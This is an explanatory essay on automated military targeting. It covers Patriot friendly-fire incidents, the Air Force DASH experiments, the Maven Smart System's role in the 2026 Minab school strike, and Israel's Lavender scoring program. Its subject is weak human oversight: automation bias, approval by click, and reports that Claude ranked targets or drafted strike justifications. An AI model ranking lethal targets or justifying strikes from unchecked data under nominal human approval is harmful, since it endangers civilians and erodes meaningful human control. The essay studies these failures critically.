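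In Hawley's view, automation calls for more expertise, because a supervisor has to understand both the battle and how the computer is handling it. After 1991, however, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Instructors drilled routines that crews could pass without learning to question a classification. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but operator training did not cover this. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, which amounts to replacing the human decision-makers.

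He makes a strong case about the kinds of error to expect. He warned the Army about them in a 1992 working paper, and an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq. He concedes that his field is much worse at predicting how many errors will occur or when. He also has no count of the times crews correctly overruled the machine, so the 2003 cases cannot show how often supervision works.

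Inattention also does not explain both incidents equally well. The crew that shot down the Tornado looked at the symbol and checked for a reply, so greater alertness alone would not have saved the aircraft. They needed better data and a reason to doubt the classification. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley's version is right, a director who had the launchers' settings in mind could have avoided the launch.

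### The case for letting the machine fire

The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. They were slower than many ballistic missiles, but their short range and the wish to destroy any chemical warheads at high altitude made them fairly demanding targets. A Central Command spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that the batteries did not engage six other Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were predicted to land.

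Hawley himself accepts near-autonomous operation against large salvos. If nine missiles arrive together and an officer spends ten seconds checking each one, the ninth check begins after 80 seconds, by which time that missile may have landed. Supervisors can also restrict the system so much that it can't keep up. Air defence is the strongest case for machine speed because a delay can be as deadly as a mistake and the enemy determines how quickly defenders must respond.

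Misidentification can still occur when people decide whether to fire. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes chose to fire on an Iranian airliner, an incident the U.S. Department of Defense examined in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) recounts how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another over the Red Sea in December 2024. The crew had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Task & Purpose reported that Navy investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter pilot mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, according to Wall Street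 Journal sources cited in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026).

### What changed afterwards

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force first responded by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from Air Force controllers. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because crews often have too little time to request approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

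The Army later added oversight to engagement decisions and used cases like those from Iraq to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. It also tried moving the firing decision from the two people in the van to a battalion centre with a wider view of the airspace. The results were mixed. In a test of this arrangement and new software, Hawley found that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions behind them were still "all-too-frequent". A decade later he wrote that training was not substantially longer and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

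Some remedies reduce the number of false alarms that a supervisor has to catch and have little to do with supervising the computer. The British recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### From the sky to the ground

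Ballistic missiles are unusually well suited to automated targeting. They follow a path that few other objects share, they carry no people, and radar can show roughly where they will land. Intercepting one usually endangers fewer bystanders than bombing a street, although debris still falls. Once radar has established that an object is a missile heading for a defended area, there is little to debate about whether to fire.

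Ground targets rarely have such a clear physical signature. A pickup truck may carry fighters in the morning and a family in the afternoon, and even a correct identification does not settle whether to attack. In a town, civilian vehicles may far outnumber military ones. A targeting system would then have to pick out a few enemy targets among many vehicles it must not attack, as Patriot had to among 41,000 friendly flights, but civilian cars have no transponders to answer a query.

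Patriot's history shows the danger of moving automation from one setting to another. Safeguard's logic suited a nuclear attack at the edge of space, but it became dangerous at lower altitudes, where the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Using such logic against ground targets would add civilians and buildings to the clutter. There would often be less time pressure, too. A battery under missile attack may have seconds to respond, whereas the truck-mounted launcher in the earlier example needs perhaps half an hour in its clearing, which is long enough to check it with a second sensor and for an officer to ask who else is there.

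## The US Air Force's DASH experiments: machine planners against human planners

Patriot's computer works in the last minutes before a missile lands, but most decisions in an air war come earlier and take longer. Planners have to choose which aircraft will attack a target, what weapon it will carry, where it will refuel and what will jam the radars along its route. In 2025 the US Air Force compared people and software at this kind of work in three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable, against 48 per cent of the human staff's. This is the most direct public comparison of human and machine battle managers, but the two sides did not compete on equal terms.

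### One function at a time

The Air Force based the series on a model that divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Battle management, or directing forces during a fight, has 13 functions, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that instructors already teach them to new battle managers. In each DASH round, software teams had about two weeks to write a tool for one of these functions.

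DASH 1, in April 2025, tested software for working out whether something on the map can be attacked, rescued or resupplied, and which of these the rules permit. American and Canadian battle managers first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell seven-fold with the software. The tools generated three times as many valid solutions and made errors about as often as people did. Because every crew used the software second, some of the gain may have come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold difference.

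### DASH 2: many more plans, and more bad ones

DASH 2 took place in July 2025 and covered the function "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system against an identified target, the same kind of pairing that ACK automated. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the job is slow because a single attack may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence plane in support and a data link between them. Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities were also available in the scenario. The programmers tried their tools in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers. Each tool produced a ranked list, in many cases with reasons, and a person chose from it.

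The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was on par with that of the human teams. For one company, a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90.

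Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the series, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters that September. He said software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. But the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was cloudy. Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time for checks, and expected later versions to take such factors into account. He still wanted a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

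The speed figures are hard to reconcile. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a 400-fold improvement based on the time per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. Claude's figures of ten machine plans to three human ones are also far from 30 times as many. The officers may have been describing different tools or different problems. All the figures show that the software was much faster, but none reliably measures how much time a commander would save.

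Claude's warning and the claim that software and people made errors at similar rates can both be true, because the software produced so many more plans. It generated 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. If 70 per cent are valid, an officer receives 90 invalid options per problem, while a human team that produces three plans with the same error rate has about one. The 90 do little harm if the software ranks them at the bottom. The most important rate is therefore how often the top-ranked option is valid, which neither the Pentagon nor Ohlund gave.

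The human planners did not always know enough to spot the bad options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the software because it suggested options he would not have considered, such as watching a target from space instead of sending a reconnaissance aircraft into danger, but these were also the options he was least able to check.

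Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, proposed keeping the uses of AI narrow so that people would still have a fair idea of what the results should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This approach gives up part of the benefit because the software isn't used on the problems that people find hardest.

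### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48

In September 2025 the third round moved on to complete courses of action. Besides choosing a weapon, a tool had to work out a route, timing, fuel and supporting forces. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the problems, and seven teams, six of them from companies, supplied software. The tasks included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The human planners had one hour.

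Ohlund announced the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official article by Henley. The machines' recommendations were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods", and 97 per cent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce.

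Henley's article does not give the number of plans, the other tools' scores or how the judges decided which plans were viable. If the percentages are simple shares of plans, a score that rounds to 97 per cent requires at least 29 plans, and one that rounds to 48 per cent requires at least 21. With that many plans, luck cannot plausibly explain why one tool did far better than the people on this test.

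The article compares the best tool with the human average, so it does not show how much better a typical tool did. Picking the best tool after the event also tends to overstate its ability, because its score partly reflects luck. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each produces 30 plans, and each plan has an 80 per cent chance of being viable. The luckiest tool would score close to 90 per cent. A commander buying software could reasonably choose the winner, but would have to test it again on new problems to learn how good it was. The best human crew's score would also have been a useful comparison.

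Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the human planners were working outside their training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners normally worked with classified systems and real performance data, but in the experiment they had unclassified approximations. The organisers also deliberately put them under time pressure.

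Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Some of the human planners forgot or misremembered figures when they needed them. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Before the clock started, the winning company's programmers had also put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for their software. The humans' 48 per cent may therefore partly reflect how well people memorise an unfamiliar spreadsheet, and an ordinary searchable database might have raised it.

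Testing people this way can be justified, because in a war with China or Russia staffs would face unrehearsed problems under stress, and a tool that can handle 20 pages of new facts would be valuable. The software had no experience of these problems either. But the earlier rounds had found machine and human errors about equal, and DASH 3 came only two months after DASH 2. The tools may have improved very quickly, or the new conditions may have reduced the people's performance much more than the machines'. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

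The 97 per cent figure is harder to interpret because the simulation could not fully represent weather. Staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 was one that used an infrared weapon under cloud. A tool that made the same mistake could have scored well in DASH 3 if nobody added cloud over the target.

In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps needed to produce an executable plan. If that step drops from 19 minutes to one while the other 12 take five minutes each, the total falls from 79 minutes to 61, a reduction of less than a quarter. Automating all 13 would save more time but would let errors accumulate. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 13 would be right only about 67 per cent of the time. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational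 use or could replace human planners by itself.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give the people and the software the same prepared data and count the hours spent preparing it. The crews would include specialists from each service, as a joint headquarters does, and work on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Some crews would start with the software and others without it, so practice did not favour one side. Judges would score the plans without knowing who or what had written them, and the Air Force would publish every tool's results.

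The test would also have to compare people alone, software alone and the two together, and count the time people spend checking the software's plans. The Air Force says it wants the combination. That could do worse than software alone if tired officers replace good plans with their own, or better if they catch mistakes such as the choice of an infrared weapon for a target under cloud.

Finally, viability is a minimal standard, because a viable plan can still result in the loss of two aircraft when another plan would have lost none. To find out which plans are better, the Air Force would have to play them out against an opponent who moves the launcher, jams the data link and sets out decoys.

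### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three functions in a single experiment called MASH, with the Space Force taking part. One tool listed the possible actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies wrote the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. This arrangement comes closer to a network forming its own kill chains than any single DASH tool did. But if the first tool does not list jamming as an option, the third will never plan for it, and the officer at the end will see a menu that looks complete but leaves jamming out.

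After a week of practice, Captain Adam Sochia, a participating battle manager, estimated that his team could complete five or six taskings with the tool in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that data analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the previous results.

Another DASH round followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, while the crews were working, and that the experiment drew on game theory, the study of choices that depend on what an opponent does. Both additions address weaknesses of the 2025 rounds. The article reports faster work but gives no figures comparing people with machines.

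### Replacing the planner or the commander

At the tactical level, the results support handing software much of the searching and drafting, so that people can spend their time choosing and correcting plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Sochia's rate of six taskings an hour leaves ten minutes for each, which is enough for a real check unless headquarters responds to the faster pace by sending many more. DASH did not measure whether officers defer to bad advice under such pressure.

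Ohlund sees the software as doing a staff officer's job. He explained that a battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace, but prepares the options for a general who does. If software replaces the staff officer, the general keeps that authority but loses a person who could explain why an option was missing.

None of this tests planning at the operational level. The Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024) includes an account of the Air Force's approach that treats planning as a separate field from battle management, with 12 functions of its own. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Each model read ten to twelve documents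 about an invented crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model then marked the brief against a list of requirements written by experts, who produced 1,257 requirements across ten crises.

The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements that could be answered from a single document, but only 33 per cent of those that required a judgement no document contained. In one scenario, American forces were protecting Cuban civilians while also preparing, only on paper, for regime change. A good brief had to recognise that these aims conflicted and keep them separate. At least 60 per cent of failures were omissions. Each brief also made three to five of the mistakes the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

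These scores do not show that people would do better, because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison. A planning team needs a week or more to write one. Human planners also disagreed about what counted as a pass, and four who marked the same 190 items split two against two on 26 of them. Most of the authors work for Scale AI, which advertises elsewhere that its own agents cut planning time by 36 per cent, but that claim covers only speed.

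Omissions are harder to catch than errors like the infrared weapon under the cloud, because the page contains no wrong sentence to correct. In one brief, a model replaced the names of seven partner governments with "willing regional partners". An officer would have to know the source documents to notice the loss, and reading them closely is a large part of the work the software was supposed to save.

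## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American staffs used software for work similar to that in the DASH experiments, but with real targets instead of invented ones. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. This decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or plans but leaves the formal decision to a human. On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab that the military's target database still listed as a naval facility. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

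### From raw data to an approved strike

Maven first merges data from sources including radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this.

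Image-recognition software then marks objects that might be targets. It usually gives each mark a confidence score for how closely the object matches the pictures the software learned from. The score does not measure whether a building is still in military use. Someone has to set the threshold score above which a mark reaches an analyst. If 20 launchers were hidden among several hundred lorries, a high threshold might bring up 12 launchers and 3 lorries, while a low one might bring up 18 launchers and 40 lorries.

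Maven's rate of correct identification is roughly 60 per cent, according to the Pentagon's own data, cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Airwars, a research group that documents civilian deaths in war, reports in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that the rate can fall below 30 per cent in deserts, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

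Staff can ask Maven for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. For each target, the program proposes the unit best placed to strike, the munitions and the direction of attack. Klare writes that after a strike it goes through the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. Maven therefore assists with every step of the kill chain except the attack itself.

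Under American doctrine, a target also needs approval from a commander, who must distinguish military from civilian objects. Target vetting, a further check on whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In Maven, officers plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A click can record that an officer approved a target, but it doesn't show what the officer examined before approving it.

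### From drone video to a twenty-person cell

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone footage automatically. Google supplied technology until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's algorithms were first used in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

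An early case shows that detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it. In 2019, while American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat, who said he was being driven home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The military rejected his claim that the victims were civilians.

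The best-known claim about Maven comes from a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that a cell of about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps could use it to do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the intelligence agency that runs Project Maven, said the small team had outperformed the larger one. He also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield".

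A staff reduction that large is plausible if the older cell spent much of its time finding data and passing it on. But the comparison measures only output, and a cell of 20 has fewer people who might know that a building has changed hands.

### Counting the first day's targets

Reports differ on how many targets Maven generated on the first day of the war. According to Military Times, The Washington Post reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. The Decoder writes that a language model inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, but in the Post's account that is the number of targets struck, and the software may have generated far fewer.

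Some of the other targets presumably came from older lists. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. None of these reports gives the share of struck targets that software had proposed.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign, an average of about 340 a day, and described them all as legitimate military targets. The first day's total was roughly three times that average. Klare notes that The New York Times and other news organisations reported destroyed civilian facilities.

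Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom) and ran the campaign, credited AI with helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

### Conflicting reports about Claude

The language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Klare dates its integration to late 2024. Reports differ on what Claude did in the war.

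The New York Times describes the most limited role for Claude. According to Futurism, the newspaper's sources said that Claude worked with Maven to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". Klare describes the combined system as generating and ranking target lists, without separating Claude's part from the rest. Military Times says that Claude itself ranked the targets "semi-autonomously" and drafted legal justifications for each strike. The Decoder says that Claude suggested the targets.

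The differences affect how much judgement was left to people. A point of interest prompts an officer to look more closely, whereas a ranked list influences what gets attacked first. A drafted legal justification goes further, because it supplies reasoning that a lawyer or commander would otherwise have to work out. If a model drafts one from a database entry that lists a school as a naval facility, the justification may be well written and still rest on false information.

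Several of these accounts could be true at once. Maven contains more than one program, and reporters may have credited Claude with work done by image-recognition software or an ordinary database query. The system's logs could show which program did the work, but the Pentagon has not published them. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI.

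Even members of Congress seem unsure whether AI played any part in choosing targets in Iran. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, said in November that there was no reason to think it had, but that she needed to be certain, according to *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA24. Cooper and Stanley had publicly described AI's role months earlier. Gillibrand may have meant only the school strike, since she had just been talking about a bombed girls' school.

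### The school in Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. The Washington Post found, in an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school had a website.

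Missiles struck the compound three times on the morning of 28 February, according to Just Security. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Bloomberg's sources counted two missiles, perhaps leaving out one that probably landed nearby. Missile fragments and video of the attack on the neighbouring base suggested that the missiles were Tomahawks, American cruise missiles that no other country in the war is known to use.

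Early death tolls were higher than most later ones. In March, UN and Iranian officials put the toll at 168 or more, and some news reports said 175. A UN fact-finding mission later cited the Minab prosecutor's April figure of 156, including 120 pupils, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. The news agency EFE's breakdown in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) adds up to the same total: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Most of the pupils killed at the school were boys, although many reports call it a girls' school.

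After months of checking names, Airwars identified 157 dead, 123 of them children, and puts the full toll between 157 and 168, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The two counts of children may differ because not every child who died there was necessarily a pupil.

Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, people briefed on a preliminary finding told the New York Times. At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. But that tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, yet nobody updated the database.

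That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The problem predates the Iran war. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

According to the New York Times, the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, separate entrances and play area were already there, so its age alone does not explain the mistake. Semafor points out that reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the database. A walled block with a yard next to a naval base may look ordinary to someone expecting a military building.

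### AI, people, tempo or missing links

The best-supported explanation is that a database entry was false and people did not check it. Hurried planning and misplaced trust in Maven probably made it less likely that anyone would catch the error. Much of this account relies on statements from anonymous officials.

Nothing published so far shows that Maven misread an image or decided to attack by itself. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the strike was almost certainly aimed at coordinates somebody had supplied. He thought the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. But if the database listed the school building itself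 as a target, being farther from the base would not have protected it.

Later reports described a larger role for Maven. Bloomberg reported that it had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven could have done so without malfunctioning, because a program that ranks sites from a database can recommend one that is wrongly labelled.

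According to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's unpublished findings, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

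If both statements are right, officers relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was never meant to perform. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The Patriot crews in 2003 trusted a classification that the computer had made, whereas some Centcom staff apparently trusted Maven to catch errors that it wasn't checking for. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Palantir built tools after the attack to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

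The criticism of human checking applies regardless of what Maven did. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. Bloomberg's sources mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians.

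Planners also appear to have been short of time. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and hundreds of late additions to the lists gave staff more to review. Still, the false entry had been in the database for years and could have been corrected in peacetime.

The United States and Israel also chose when to attack, unlike a Patriot crew under missile fire. One military argument for hitting many targets at once is that commanders and launchers scatter after the first strikes. That argument is much weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for years. Staff could have delayed the strike on the building until the second day to check a recent image.

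The missing link between databases is the best-documented technical failure. The military could quickly send a target from its database to a missile, but it had no fast way to get the analyst's correction into that database. Connecting more systems to Maven's output would therefore only have passed the false entry along faster.

A link alone would not have been enough either, because someone would still have had to act on the note. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. If such a check flagged one target in twenty, staff would have had about 50 of the first day's 1,000 targets to review. An enemy who knew about the check could label a barracks as a school, so a person would need to examine each flag, but that risk does not justify skipping the check.

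### An inquiry without a published report

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and had not published its conclusions by the start of December 2026. A US official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. In May Cooper told the House of Representatives that the impact was linked to an American attack, but the US government has still not formally accepted responsibility, according to ABC Color. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike.

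In October Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. These deadlines would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished.

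Pressure from elsewhere has grown. In September, the UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. In late November, a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case brought by victims' relatives. Democrats, who have led the calls for the report, will control both houses of Congress and their subpoena power from 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

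The House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on 16 September on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to give people control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They also raised the military's limited ability to tell whether AI had contributed to civilian harm.

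### Strikes without a record of AI use

An earlier case shows how limited that ability is. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, later said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

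When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Centcom spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. If Centcom cannot tell which strikes used AI, the lack of any indication in this case is weak evidence that AI was not used.

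Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that investigated the technology used in choosing the target. Intelligence products are easier to trace, at least in principle, because Whitworth's agency created a standard disclosure for AI-generated ones. An investigator would need that disclosure to stay with the information until it reached the strike file.

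Without such records, nobody outside the military can compare error rates with and without AI. Shabibi compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived and found that it had increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. This finding counts against confident claims that such software protects civilians. It can't show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed, and how many strikes Maven aided remains classified.

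The National Archives has said that federal agencies should keep records of AI use and its results when they rely on them to make decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. For an air strike, a useful record would identify the program that proposed the target, the database entry and images behind the proposal, and the material the approving officer opened. At Minab, such a record would show whether anyone looked at a picture of the school before the missile launch.

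## Human approval under pressure: Israel's Lavender and experiments on deference to AI advice

An officer who approves a machine's proposals still makes the decision as long as he can recognise a bad proposal and is free to refuse it. Israeli intelligence officers have described how they approved the killing of targets in Gaza proposed by a program named Lavender. Researchers have also run experiments, using pictures of aircraft, that measure how readily people give up their own judgement when an algorithm contradicts it. The testimony and the experiments both concern whether a person who approves a machine's proposals is still deciding.

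### How Lavender scored people

In April 2024 the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. It reported that the army had used an AI program to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. Another program, the Gospel, marked buildings.

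Lavender scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, according to the article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics that such a machine could use to identify militants, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

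In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabeled learning. Such a program learns from confirmed examples of one group and from many people whose status is unknown, so it has no confirmed examples of civilians. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone.

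The army also had to choose the score at which a person became a target. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said the list peaked at 37,000 people but changed constantly because it depended on that score. On days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. As with Maven's confidence scores, lowering the threshold probably increased the share of mistakes as well as the number of names.

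About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90 per cent correctly. The resulting error rate of 10 per cent is accurate to within a few percentage points, but only for the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than being a fighter. One source who had worked with the data scientists said they had trained the program partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 means 3,700 people wrongly marked, and the true number was probably higher if the list peaked when the threshold was low.

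### Twenty seconds

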